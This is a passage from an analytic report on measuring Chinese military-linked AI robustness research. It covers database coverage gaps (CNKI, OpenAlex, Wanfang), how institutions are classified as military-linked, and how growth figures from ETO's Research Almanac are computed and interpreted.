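The same sources also contain evidence for searching CNKI. In computer vision, which covers most work on fooling or hardening sensors, only 24 percent of clusters depended on the English papers, the lowest share of the three named fields. In 2020, PLA universities still published more of their AI research in CNKI than outside it. Even for the Seven Sons, an analyst without CNKI would have missed about half of the AI papers from 2018.

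The overall 93 percent may not hold for robustness papers, because the topic is so small. CSET's worldwide clusters suggest a rate of 3 papers in every 1,000, which would mean the security forces wrote about 166 robustness papers in the decade. About 11 of these would be outside CNKI if they followed the general pattern, or 83 if they followed the Seven Sons' 2018 pattern. Even if all 166 were in English, they would have little effect on the overall figure, since they would make up less than 5 percent of the 3,734 English AI papers.

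The language of publication probably varies by topic. A paper that attacks a standard image classifier on public data is likely to appear at an English-language conference, while one on keeping an infrared seeker locked on through flares is more likely to appear in a Chinese engineering journal. If so, an English-only count would cover adversarial examples fairly well but would cover interference and decoys, which are closer to weapons, poorly. Nobody has published a breakdown of language by topic. An analyst could estimate it with little effort by taking two or three laboratories, one of them at a PLA university, and running the Chinese and English search terms on everything they published in a few recent years.

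### Foreign access to CNKI since 2021

Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023) cites an estimate that CNKI holds more than 90 percent of the scholarly work published in China. CSET had a licensed copy through East View when it did its research, but Chinese regulators have since made access from abroad less reliable.

The first limits came after China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into CNKI in May 2022. The resulting copyright problems led to restrictions on parts of the journal collection, according to the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). That June the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a separate investigation on the grounds that CNKI held "sensitive information" on major projects, significant technological achievements and core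 technologies, according to the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*. Research on military AI could easily fall under that description.

On April 1, 2023, CNKI suspended foreign downloads of theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics. Its *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services* to customers cites China's rules on sending data across borders, in force since September 2022. The suspension did not cover academic journals, and researchers said in The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) that they had been able to carry on.

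Much of this material came back in the spring of 2024. East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2024) shows conference proceedings available again by March, along with a trial reopening of theses in literature, education and economics. Theses in other subjects followed in April, as Stanford Libraries' *Chinese electronic resources* confirms. But in April 2024 East View still listed patents and CNKI's citation database as suspended. One bundled product offered only abstracts and index entries for theses outside the three subject groups that had reopened first, which is enough to count a thesis but not to find out what its author did.

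The librarians also asked CNKI to stop deleting the index entries of withdrawn items, a problem that matters more for counting. An analyst can still count a paper after CNKI removes its full text, but if CNKI also removes the index entry, the paper no longer appears in searches. A count of 2018 papers retrieved today may therefore be lower than the same count retrieved in 2020, and if the deleted papers were the sensitive ones, the loss would be heaviest in military subjects. Analysts can detect these deletions by saving every record with the date of the search and comparing the saved records with later results.

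CSET's own collection has changed even more. In May 2022 it combined six datasets, including CNKI, according to the notes to CSET's country-comparison tool. ETO's *Documentation* for the current version lists five sources: The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The collection no longer includes CNKI, Dimensions or Web of Science. ETO says Chinese policies make Chinese-language data hard to get, so it limits its public research tool to English-language work.

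So nobody can repeat the 2021 brief's analysis on ETO's present data. An analyst who combined the old counts with new ones would see an apparent collapse in PLA publishing. If the language split had stayed the same and the new sources held no Chinese-language papers, the new series would have only 7 papers for every 100 in the old one.

### Wanfang, OpenAlex and the international databases

The nearest substitute for CNKI is Wanfang Data, a company that has sold Chinese databases since 1993 with backing from an institute of the Ministry of Science and Technology. Zhang and colleagues used it as their benchmark for Chinese journals. They note that Wanfang and its two main rivals each omit some of the 1,987 titles in Peking University Library's list of core journals. They had access to the complete database because one of them works at Wanfang. Outsiders normally search it through a subscription,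 which is much slower for downloading tens of thousands of records.

OpenAlex is a free alternative that anyone can download in full, but Zhang and colleagues found only 734 of the 1,987 core journals (37 percent) in it, and only 24 percent of the articles from those 734. If the missing journals are about as large as the covered ones, OpenAlex has around 9 percent of the articles in core journals. In aerospace and aviation, where many defense papers appear, it had 6 of 25 journals.

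Coverage also varies greatly from year to year. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) investigates why China's output appears to catch up with America's by 2011 and then fall steeply until 2016. Between 2003 and 2011, OpenAlex and its predecessor, Microsoft Academic Graph, took 60 to 70 percent of their Chinese papers from CNKI. By 2016 that share was close to zero. When Zheng and colleagues removed all the CNKI records, the peak and the dip disappeared. They suspect that CNKI had tightened access for overseas users and so blocked automated collection, though they have no direct evidence. The timing is especially bad for measuring robustness research, because work on adversarial examples took off around 2017, just after the CNKI records had nearly disappeared.

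The affiliation data are weak too, and an analyst can't identify a PLA paper without them. Zhang and colleagues found a linked institution for only 44 percent of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex. Many of the records list only the first author. If a civilian university and a naval academy published a ship-recognition paper together and the civilian author came first, such a record would omit the naval author, and the paper would count as civilian.

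Web of Science and Dimensions have better authorship records, but they mostly cover English-language journals. arXiv, the preprint server, provides free full text, and PLA authors who want an international audience do post there. Its records often lack affiliations, so the analyst has to take them from the first page of each paper.

| Database | Chinese-language papers | Affiliations | Access from abroad |
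|---|---|---|---|
| CNKI | Widest coverage, over 90% of China's scholarly publications by one estimate | As the authors state them | Subscription; some collections cut off in 2023, most back in 2024 |
| Wanfang | Most core journals | Fuller than in OpenAlex | Subscription |
| Web of Science | Few | Addresses for all listed authors | Subscription; the license restricts sharing data |
| Dimensions | Few | Organizations by author | Commercial license for bulk use |
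| OpenAlex | 37% of core journals, 24% of their articles | Institution linked for 44% of Chinese journal articles | Free, including bulk download |
| arXiv | Almost none | Often missing from the record | Free, with full text |

The choice of database can change a study's main finding. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* compares its own figures for 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which relies on Web of Science. ASPI found that Chinese researchers led in highly cited machine-learning papers, while CSET found that Americans did. The two organizations also selected papers, credited countries and calculated citation ranks differently, so the database explains only part of the gap.

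For counting PLA work on robustness, it is sensible to use CNKI or Wanfang for Chinese-language papers and Web of Science or Dimensions for English ones, with arXiv as a supplement. OpenAlex is useful for the English papers if an analyst can't afford a subscription, but its count of Chinese-language papers isn't worth publishing.

### Duplicates, translations and late records

Combining databases can produce duplicate records of the same paper. ETO's merging procedure treats two records as one article if they match on two of four items: title, abstract, reference list and DOI, the permanent code publishers register for a paper. One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. The procedure also checks for near-identical text.

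These rules work well within one language, but they will count most papers published in both Chinese and English twice. Suppose the ship-recognition team publishes in a Chinese journal in 2023 and presents an English version at a conference in 2024. The titles, abstracts, DOIs and years all differ, and 王 doesn't match Wang. Only the reference lists could link the two versions, and Zhang and colleagues found references for just 7 percent of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex. A measure of research effort should probably count the two versions as one paper, which means matching authors and topics by hand for at least a sample.

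A single Chinese article can have two records because CNKI and Wanfang's parent institute both register DOIs in China, and some journals register with both. OpenAlex also takes records from a Japanese platform that may list the same Chinese article twice, once under an English title and once under a Japanese one.

Translated abstracts cause a different error. Many Chinese journals print an English title and abstract above a Chinese text, and software that checks only those will label the paper as English. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAlex had labeled 92 percent of articles from Chinese-language journals as English and 5 percent as Chinese. OpenAlex has since improved its labels, but any count of English-language papers from older data includes some written in Chinese.

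The translations are still useful because they let an analyst run an English classifier over Chinese papers. ETO uses this approach to offer free AI tags for any OpenAlex work with an English title or abstract. But a translator may render 抗干扰 as "anti-jamming", "anti-interference" or "interference suppression", and a classifier trained on computer-science preprints may not link any of these terms to robustness.

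Databases take time to add new papers, so their counts for recent years are always too low. This may have affected the 2021 brief, for which Murdick and colleagues searched in October 2020. In their data, worldwide output fell by just under 2 percent a year from 2017 to 2019, though science probably did not shrink in those years. If late records caused most of that fall, they also caused part of the 3 percent decline in the security forces' output, and the 18 percent growth figure for AI papers is, if anything, too low. Chinese journals add to the delay when they assign a DOI but activate it only later. Dates can also be wrong, as with a 2012 paper Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAlex dated 2026. A careful analyst leaves out the latest year or two and repeats the search later to see how much the totals have grown.

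### Journals that no database holds

Some military periodicals circulate only inside the armed forces, marked 军内发行 ("for distribution within the military"), and outside analysts can't expect to find them in a commercial database. How much robustness research they contain is unknown. CSET found few papers by the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department, and suggests that their staff may publish under other affiliations or that the work may be classified. Murdick and colleagues take the small number of papers from the armed police as a sign that the force keeps more of its research private than the ordinary police do, but it may simply do less research.

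An analyst can get some idea of what CNKI misses from the reference lists of PLA papers in the database. A journal that these papers cite often but that has no entries in CNKI is either restricted or unindexed. If a fifth of the references in papers on target recognition are to such journals, the count is missing a substantial part of the literature. If almost none are, the result is harder to interpret, because authors who publish openly may not have permission to cite restricted work.

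## Deciding which institutions are military-linked

After a search returns papers with author affiliations, the analyst has to decide which affiliations count as military-linked. A PLA naval academy is an easy case. Tsinghua University is harder to classify because it is a civilian university that does defense work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that it won seven AI-related defense contracts in 2023 and 2024. One was for software that generates virtual targets for drones. The contract's Chinese title contains 对抗, which can mean "adversarial" or "confrontation", so the targets could be adversarial examples or just simulated opponents. Including or excluding Tsinghua and a few dozen similar universities can change the number of papers counted severalfold.

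### Three circles

It helps to think of the institutions as three circles, each containing the one before.

The PLA circle consists of bodies under the Central Military Commission, including the Academy of Military Sciences, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the services' engineering universities, military hospitals, and units that identify themselves by number in their papers.

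The defense-industry circle adds the state-owned companies that build weapons, along with their research institutes. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes military electronics, has dozens of such institutes. The circle also includes the Seven Sons and the laboratories that the Chinese state has designated for defense research.

The civilian circle adds ordinary universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and firms, but only those with documented defense work, such as a contract or a cooperation agreement with a weapons maker. The Academy is so large that each of its institutes needs its own check. McFaul and colleagues found that 44 of its affiliates had bid for AI-related defense contracts.

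Researchers at one university can belong in different circles. Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan is a civilian university that hosts a defense laboratory for processing multispectral images. An author who lists the laboratory as an affiliation belongs in the defense-industry circle, while a colleague in another department belongs in the civilian circle at most. If the publication record lists only the university, the analyst can't tell the two apart and will place some defense researchers in a circle too far from the military.

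Chinese policy makes it harder to separate military-linked institutions from civilian ones. Under "military-civil fusion" (军民融合), which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping has expanded, the state encourages civilian laboratories and companies to work for the military and wants technology to move in both directions. McFaul and colleagues note that Beijing now uses the phrase less in public, though its goals for the defense sector have not changed. What institutions do for the military varies widely, so the analyst needs evidence about each one. If the policy alone counted as a link, every Chinese science and engineering institution would be military-linked, and a count of military-linked papers would include all Chinese papers.

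### What counts as evidence

An author's stated affiliation is the best evidence of a military link, and for PLA institutions it is usually enough. The errors are mainly missed links, since an author with both a military and a civilian post may list only the civilian one.

Co-authorship can place a paper in more than one circle. In CSET's 2021 data, 56 of the 106 papers in the air force's most active research cluster had co-authors from the Seven Sons. The usual solution is to count each paper once, in the innermost circle that any of its authors belongs to. However, co-authorship is weak evidence that an institution is itself military-linked. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville wrote 88 papers with Chinese defense laboratories between January 2019 and July 2025, more than any other American university, but that doesn't make Tennessee a Chinese military institution. Co-authorship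 alone shouldn't put a Chinese university in the civilian circle either.

Funding acknowledgments are better evidence about a particular paper, especially when the grant's name mentions defense, as with the 国防科技173计划 fund. But authors may leave a grant out, and a listed grant may have paid for little of the work. The same problem arises with American grants. Some papers coauthored with Chinese defense laboratories credited the operating contracts of entire US national laboratories, worth $247 billion in all.

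A laboratory's official designation for defense research identifies an author's military links more precisely than a university's name does. But China publishes no complete current list of these laboratories, so analysts piece one together from old web pages, job advertisements and professors' biographies. This method finds the laboratories that publish information about themselves, and university-run laboratories generally disclose the most and military-run ones the least. *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025), from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, raised the number of known laboratories of the top defense type from 56 to 98 in one revision. An analyst who switched to the new directory halfway through a time series would record a jump in military-linked papers caused entirely by the longer list.

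A supplier record, such as a contract notice, shows that the military paid an institution for something, but not that the institution's researchers do military work, since the military may have bought drones or a database. A contract won in 2024 is also weak evidence that the institution had military links when it published a paper in 2015. For measuring a trend, it is safer to apply one fixed list of institutions to every year and publish the list with the count.

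### Names that change or conceal

Even a complete list of military-linked institutions will miss papers if its names don't match those in the publication records. The Chinese name of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) was 国防科学技术大学 until 2017, when it became 国防科技大学. A search for the newer name does not find the older one, because the older one has two extra characters, 学 and 术, in the middle.

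The PLA's 2024 reorganization caused more of these breaks. Its Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou moved from the Strategic Support Force to the new Cyberspace Force. The university's researchers have signed papers as 解放军信息工程大学, 战略支援部队信息工程大学 and, most recently, 网络空间部队信息工程大学. Searching for the shared part, 信息工程大学, finds all three, but it also finds 南京信息工程大学 and 成都信息工程大学, civilian universities in Nanjing and Chengdu that the analyst has to remove by name.

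The reorganization mostly moved people from one PLA body to another, so it distorts counts for single institutions much more than the total for the PLA circle, if the list contains every new name. Papers take time to appear, so some from 2025 still carry the old affiliations.

Many operational PLA units publish under a five-digit cover number instead of their real designation. The best known is Unit 61398 (61398部队) in Shanghai, which the American security company Mandiant linked to hacking in 2013. A search for five digits followed by 部队 ("unit" or "troops") will catch most of these papers in Chinese. In English the same unit may appear as "Unit", "Troops" or "Army", with the number before or after. The number identifies the author as PLA but does not show what the unit does. The PLA has also reassigned numbers in past reforms, so a publication series for one number may cover two different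 units.

Defense companies and weapons laboratories often use public names that sound civilian. The Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute is CETC's 13th Research Institute. The Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing is the 9th Institute of China's nuclear weapons complex. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *CASI database of China's National Defense Industrial Base* lists one missile-simulation laboratory under several Chinese names and at least three English ones, including "Science and Technology on Special System Simulation Laboratory".

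English names cause the most trouble because they tend to drop the word "defense". A laboratory in Chengdu is called 通信抗干扰技术国防科技重点实验室 in Chinese, roughly "national defense key laboratory of anti-interference communication technology". Its English name is the "National Key Laboratory of Science and Technology on Communications", which omits both "defense" and "anti-interference". Two institutes also run separate defense laboratories for high-power microwaves that share a name. China is now merging its civilian and defense laboratories into one national system, which will probably make the names even less informative.

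The solution is a table that lists every known name of each institution in both languages, with the dates each name was used, the parent body and the circle. Because such a table takes a long time to build, analysts usually start from existing lists.

### The tracker and the directories

The most widely used list is the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) China Defence Universities Tracker. The 2019 original covered more than 160 institutions. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, it identified nearly 200 defense laboratories and 400 fields of study that the Chinese government had marked as having "defence characteristics" across nearly 100 civilian universities. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) reports that the current version covers more than 180 universities. The database also covers about 50 PLA institutions and 12 state-owned defense conglomerates, so it includes institutions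 from all three circles.

ASPI's tracker gives each institution a risk rating from low to very high. ASPI designed the ratings to help universities and governments decide whether to work with a Chinese partner, so they are only a rough fit for sorting papers. A university rated "very high" has many defense ties, but the rating covers its linguists as well as its radar engineers. ASPI revised ratings in 2025 to reflect the growth of defense research and has put the tracker behind a paywall. An analyst using it should record the version date, since readers may not be able to check the entry later.

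Government lists are shorter. Only six of the 45 defense laboratories in the study described next were on the US Defense Department's list of problematic foreign institutions. *Fox in the Henhouse*, by staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP, also criticizes this gap.

### A narrow rule applied to real papers

In February 2026 the Center for Research Security & Integrity (CRSI), an American nonprofit, published a study that uses one of the strictest definitions in the field. Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, wanted to know how often American institutions write papers with Chinese defense laboratories. They counted only laboratories that the Chinese state itself designates for defense, in any of four ways:

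- "defense science and technology key laboratories", the top defense type;
- "defense core discipline laboratories", mostly at the Seven Sons;
- Ministry of Education key laboratories marked "Type B" (B类), which the ministry certifies as mainly doing defense research;
- state key laboratories without "defense" in the title that China's defense-industry regulator supervises.

The researchers began with more than 200 candidates, drawn from their own research, ASPI's tracker and the China Aerospace Studies Institute's directory. They collected the English names under which each laboratory publishes and searched the Dimensions database for articles from January 2019 to July 2025. About 2,000 records had both an American co-author and one from a candidate laboratory. They dropped papers with more than 15 authors, reasoning that any two members of such a large team have little real contact, and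 checked the status of each remaining laboratory. This left 1,793 papers with 45 laboratories, and 313 of those papers credited US federal funding.

Stoff had earlier counted about 27,000 papers that American institutions co-wrote with any Chinese institution affiliated with the military or supporting defense research, which is fifteen times as many in a period six months shorter.

The strict rule was hard to apply evenly. Stoff and colleagues found no formal defense designation for the laboratory with the most papers, the State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy at Central South University, apart from one article that called it a defense laboratory. They included it on good circumstantial evidence. In 2019 its website described its purpose as serving "national defense construction" and mentioned materials for strategic weapons, though the current version has replaced that language with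 "national strategies". Including it has a large effect on the count, since it accounts for 285 papers, about one in six. They excluded the Key Laboratory of Information Fusion Technology at Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, because they found no designation, even though an archived page described it as committed to serving national defense science and technology. The information-fusion laboratory matters more for a count of robustness research, because combining data from several sensors is much closer to the subject than metallurgy.

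Stoff and colleagues also report that only two of the 45 laboratories use "defense" in any English name, and they regard its omission from the others as deliberate concealment. Their appendix lists a third, a nuclear waste laboratory in southwest China. The changed website supports their interpretation for the Powder Metallurgy laboratory, but for most of the others the only evidence is the pattern of missing words.

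Their list of 45 laboratories would be a poor starting point for counting PLA work on robustness. It contains only laboratories with American co-authors. It also misses laboratories that publish only in Chinese, because the team lacked the resources to search CNKI for every Chinese name. The method still transfers well, and the appendix of names is useful to anyone building a table of institutions.

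### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul and colleagues identified military suppliers through procurement records. They collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contract awards published between January 2023 and December 2024, mostly for purchases by the PLA and occasionally by defense companies. They sorted the notices with keywords and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two methods gave different results. The notices list 1,560 winning organizations. They then credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations where the subsidiaries themselves reported the connection, which reduced the number of repeat winners from 439 to 338.

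Of those 338, 243 were classed as nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that do not report being state-owned. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. One, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete combat drone, a kind of sale that state-owned companies had previously made almost exclusively.

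Among repeat winners' contracts with published values, the state-owned enterprises of the old defense industry still received most of the money, $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for research institutions. A nontraditional vendor can still have state backing. The category depends on what companies write on their own websites, and Tengden had received large investments from two provincial-level governments. The notices cover only the public part of PLA purchasing, with a gap in the first four months of 2023.

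Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, 29 had a high or very high risk rating in the version of ASPI's tracker that McFaul and colleagues used, 14 had a medium or low rating, and eight were missing. A publication count limited to universities rated high or above would have left out 22 of the 51, or 43 percent. One of these, Beijing Jiaotong University, rated medium, won a contract for a module to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning (a method in which a system learns by trial and error) and an environment to verify it. The Chinese defense sector was therefore buying verification research, as this topic defines it, from a university that many lists would treat as civilian.

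How many organizations count as military-linked also depends on the contract threshold. In the data, 1,560 organizations have at least one contract, 338 have at least two, and 174 have at least three. The data don't determine which threshold is correct.

### Narrow or broad

Counting only PLA institutions makes the results easy to check. Affiliations with the National University of Defense Technology or the Academy of Military Sciences are on record, so two analysts working separately will get nearly the same list. Researchers at these institutions are also the most likely to know what the PLA needs. As the definition broadens, the count increasingly measures Chinese AI research in general, because the large civilian universities publish so much. Comparing the count with other countries also becomes harder. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory for the US Defense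 Department, so under the broadest definition every MIT paper on adversarial examples would count as American military-linked research.

The choice of definition also matters for policy, because a broad definition can produce a large number that could easily be used to justify blanket restrictions on work with Chinese universities. McFaul and colleagues warn that such restrictions could disrupt productive research, and in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick describes the "momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

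The case for a broad definition is that the PLA gets much of its AI from outside organizations. A count of PLA authors would have missed the Tsinghua and Beijing Jiaotong contracts and everything those teams publish. Differences between laboratories also suggest that secrecy is greatest at the institutions most closely tied to the military, so a low count there is the hardest to interpret.

The choice should depend on the claim. The PLA circle is right for claims about what PLA researchers work on, and adding Tsinghua would only make those claims less precise. If the claim is about the expertise the PLA could draw on, the civilian circle is more realistic. Readers will use a published figure for both purposes, so it is best to give all three totals and say which institutions each one adds.

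### One set of papers, three totals

Suppose a search finds 200 papers by Chinese institutions on fooling image recognition systems or making them harder to fool. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for a real set.

| Type of institution | Papers with at least one such author | Already counted in a smaller circle | Running total | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA bodies | 24 | 0 | 24 | 12% |
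| Defense companies, defense laboratories, Seven Sons | 58 | 14 | 68 | 34% |
| Civilian bodies with documented defense work | 110 | 30 | 148 | 74% |

The same 200 papers support a headline that the Chinese military writes an eighth of this research and another that military-linked institutions write three-quarters of it. The second column adds up to 192, which is 44 too many because some papers have authors in more than one circle.

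The largest total is also the most sensitive to how the analyst defines a military link. Suppose 50 of the 80 papers that the civilian bodies add come from universities whose only documented defense work is in a different department. If the analyst requires the link to be with the author's own laboratory or department, the total falls from 148 to 98 (49 percent), while the PLA total does not change.

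These totals don't measure how many of the papers served the military. Stoff and colleagues advise Americans to assume that a Chinese defense laboratory is looking for a military use in everything it studies. That may be sensible caution for someone deciding whether to collaborate, but it is not evidence about any particular paper. Five of the 24 PLA papers might come from military hospitals that tested whether software still finds tumors in blurred scans, and one of the 52 papers outside every circle might be the published part of a defense project whose sponsor the authors never named.

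## Measuring the volume of research and its growth

The broadest free counts of AI safety research are in ETO's Research Almanac, a dashboard of article totals by topic, country and organization. According to ETO, Chinese institutions published 6,772 English-language articles on AI safety between 2019 and 2024, or 12 percent of the world total. American institutions published 11,829, or 21 percent. Annual output rose 365 percent in China over the period and 66 percent in the United States. Among the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, 916 had Chinese authors and 1,643 had American ones. Carnegie Mellon University published the most articles overall (646), followed by Tsinghua (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), but Tsinghua had the most top-cited articles.

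ETO does not separate naval academies from medical schools in these totals. The totals are useful mainly as a baseline for a military count, and only to readers who know how ETO produced them.

### What ETO counts as AI safety

ETO defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition covers adversarial inputs, mismatches between training and use, and testing deployed systems. It also covers explainability, bias, user training and some governance research, so robustness is only one part of the total.

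The same rules would exclude some of the papers that matter most to a military analyst. ETO instructed its annotators to leave out work on improving accuracy in general and to be wary of articles that stress gains on benchmarks. Chinese engineering papers on recognizing ships in haze often describe their contribution as a few points of accuracy gained on a test set.

To apply the definition to every AI article, ETO trained a classifier. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one relevant or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them using the same written definition, and their answers matched the staff's 75 percent of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly matches on words in the title or abstract, used them to provisionally label a larger set of articles, and trained a statistical model on those labels. On a held-out set, the model had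 a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall of 79.8 percent.

The classifier both includes off-topic articles and misses relevant ones, and these errors partly cancel out. About 4,950 of China's 6,772 articles would be relevant, and the classifier would have missed about 1,250 others, for a true total near 6,200. This estimate assumes that the classifier does as well on all AI research as on the test articles, which ETO chose partly because they looked relevant. The classifier's published scores imply that about 30 percent of the test articles were relevant, whereas it selects only about 3 percent of AI articles overall. Precision usually falls as a topic gets rarer, so more than 27 percent of the articles in ETO's count may be off-topic.

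ETO also used publication year as a clue in some of its rules. If a rule treats recent articles as more likely to be about safety, the model may learn some of that tendency and exaggerate the growth. ETO has not measured this effect, but it should distort comparisons between countries less than it distorts any one country's growth rate.

### Turning 365 percent into a yearly rate

An increase of 365 percent means that output in 2024 was 4.65 times the output in 2019. There are five yearly steps between those years, so the average growth rate is:

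4.65^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.36, or 36 percent a year

An increase of 365 percent over five years equals 36 percent a year, compounded, which doubles output about every two and a quarter years. Dividing 365 by five gives 73 percent, which is too high because it ignores compounding. Growth at that rate would multiply output more than fifteenfold in five years. The American increase of 66 percent equals 11 percent a year.

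If growth was steady, the six-year totals imply that China's annual output rose from about 460 articles in 2019 to 2,130 in 2024, while US output rose from about 1,510 to 2,500. China published 57 articles for every 100 American ones over the whole period but, by these estimates, about 85 for every 100 in 2024.

A growth rate between two years depends heavily on the counts for those years, and ETO warns that its data for the two most recent years may be missing a significant number of records. If late records raise the Chinese count for 2024 by a tenth, the increase since 2019 would rise to 412 percent.

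### Why China stays at 12 percent

ETO first published these figures in an April 2024 post, *The state of global AI safety research*. It updated them in 2025 in *Still a drop in the bucket*, and the third edition is the current Almanac. The total in the last row and the final column are calculated from ETO's figures.

| Years covered | Articles | US share | China share | US share of top-cited | China share of top-cited | Chinese articles per 100 American |
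|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% | 30 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% | 40 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% | 57 |

The number of American articles fell along with the American share. Faster growth elsewhere could explain the lower share but not the lower count. Thirty percent of the earlier edition's 45,000 articles is about 13,500, and the current edition has 11,829. The current edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, a much stronger year for American output, so the count should have risen.

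The cause is ETO's 2025 overhaul of the collection behind the Almanac, described in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. ETO removed Web of Science and lost about 7 percent of its publications, spread fairly evenly across regions. It also rebuilt its records of authors' institutions and countries, and warned that this had lowered some counts. Assuming steady growth, the current data imply about 10,700 American articles for 2018 to 2023, a fifth fewer than the previous edition reported, and about 5,000 Chinese articles, 8 percent fewer. Losing Web of Science could account for nearly all of the Chinese drop but only about a third of the American one. Corrected affiliations probably account for most of the rest.

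Articles with no recorded country also lower every country's share, because ETO includes them in the world total but credits them to no country. Between the first and second editions, the total grew by 15,000. Based on ETO's percentages, only about 1,500 of the additional articles had American authors, 1,800 Chinese and 2,400 European, which leaves more than 9,000. Most of these probably had no recorded country, since India, Canada, Australia and Japan together have fewer than 6,000 articles in the entire current edition.

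China's constant 12 percent share therefore hides a rise. The number of Chinese articles per 100 American ones is a better guide, because missing country data affect it only if they are more common for one country than for the other. This ratio rose from 30 to 40 and then to 57. Part of the last increase comes from the overhaul, because the current data imply a ratio of about 47 for 2018 to 2023, compared with 40 in the previous edition. The other ten points or so reflect faster Chinese growth.

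The American share has also declined in AI research as a whole. An earlier edition of ETO's *The state of global AI research* reported that American authors contributed to 36 percent of top-cited AI articles and Chinese authors to 31 percent. ETO's current figures are 24 and 33 percent.

### Comparing growth with the rest of AI research

Chinese institutions publish more on nearly everything in AI than they did in 2019, so growth in one topic means little until it is compared with growth in the whole field. Dividing one growth factor by the other gives the change in the topic's share:

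change in share = (1 + growth of topic) / (1 + growth of all AI) − 1

Chinese AI safety articles increased 4.65-fold over the period, while all Chinese AI articles increased 2.19-fold. Safety's share of Chinese AI articles therefore rose by 112 percent, from a very low level. The American share rose by 23 percent, from a higher level.

The Almanac also has a newer page on adversarial machine learning, a topic closer to robustness than AI safety is. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists the page as an addition. The table combines figures from both pages with ETO's totals for all AI articles, and the last two columns are calculated from these figures.

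| Topic and country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Share of the country's AI articles | Change in that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, China | 6,772 | +365% | 1.5% | +112% |
| AI safety, United States | 11,829 | +66% | 4.5% | +23% |
| Adversarial machine learning, China | 8,984 | +105% | 2.0% | −6% |
| Adversarial machine learning, United States | 6,064 | −9% | 2.3% | −33% |

According to ETO, China produces 27 percent of the world's research on this narrower topic and America 18 percent. But Chinese work on it grew slightly more slowly than Chinese AI research in general. Most of the 365 percent increase must come from other parts of ETO's definition, so it is not evidence of a surge in research on attacking and hardening AI.

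China has at least 2,200 more articles on adversarial machine learning than on AI safety, so many of the former are not counted as safety research, even though ETO's definition of safety includes adversarial inputs. This is probably because ETO built the two lists differently. It trained a dedicated classifier for AI safety but does not describe one for adversarial machine learning. The newer adversarial machine learning page probably relies on ETO's general method, which compares an article's text with Wikipedia articles on each subject and could easily wrongly include papers on generative adversarial networks.

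The choice of denominator also depends on the question. Dividing an institution's robustness papers by its AI papers shows whether robustness grew as a share of its AI research. Dividing by all its papers shows whether the institution moved effort into robustness from any subject, inside or outside AI. In CSET's 2021 data, the security forces' AI papers grew while their total output shrank, so the two methods would give quite different results for them. Using an institution's own papers as the denominator also makes PLA figures more stable. If a merger or a change of database removes a third of an academy's records, its robustness papers and its total both fall by about a third, and the share hardly changes.

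The choice of which papers to count matters as much. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. It classified 4.2 percent of the papers from 2019 to 2026 as safety research, with the share rising from 0.3 to 8.3 percent. ETO's figures imply that safety made up about 3 percent of all AI articles over nearly the same years. Safety research has grown much faster at elite conferences than in ordinary journals, where most PLA papers appear.

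### Percentages from a small base

India's AI safety output grew by 1,481 percent, while American output grew by 66 percent. Assuming steady growth, India's output rose from about 65 articles to about 1,020, an increase of about 960. American output increased by about 1,000 articles.

Counts of military-linked papers usually start from even lower numbers. Suppose a PLA laboratory published 2 papers on adversarial examples in 2019 and 12 in 2024, a rise of 500 percent. If the analyst had missed one paper from 2019, the rise would be 300 percent. Chance matters too, since a laboratory that normally writes three papers a year will sometimes write one and sometimes six. A rough margin for the ratio between an early count a and a later count b comes from the standard error of its logarithm:

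SE ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

For an increase from 2 to 12 papers, the standard error of the log of the ratio is 0.76. The 95 percent range for the ratio is about 1.3 to 27, so the underlying growth could be between 34 percent and about 2,600 percent. For China's estimated 460 and 2,130 safety articles, the range for growth is only about 320 to 410 percent. These ranges account only for random variation, not for mistakes in classification.

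With numbers as low as the laboratory's, it is better to publish counts rather than percentage growth, and to combine several years. "Five papers in 2017 to 2019 and 31 in 2022 to 2024" is more informative than "up 520 percent".

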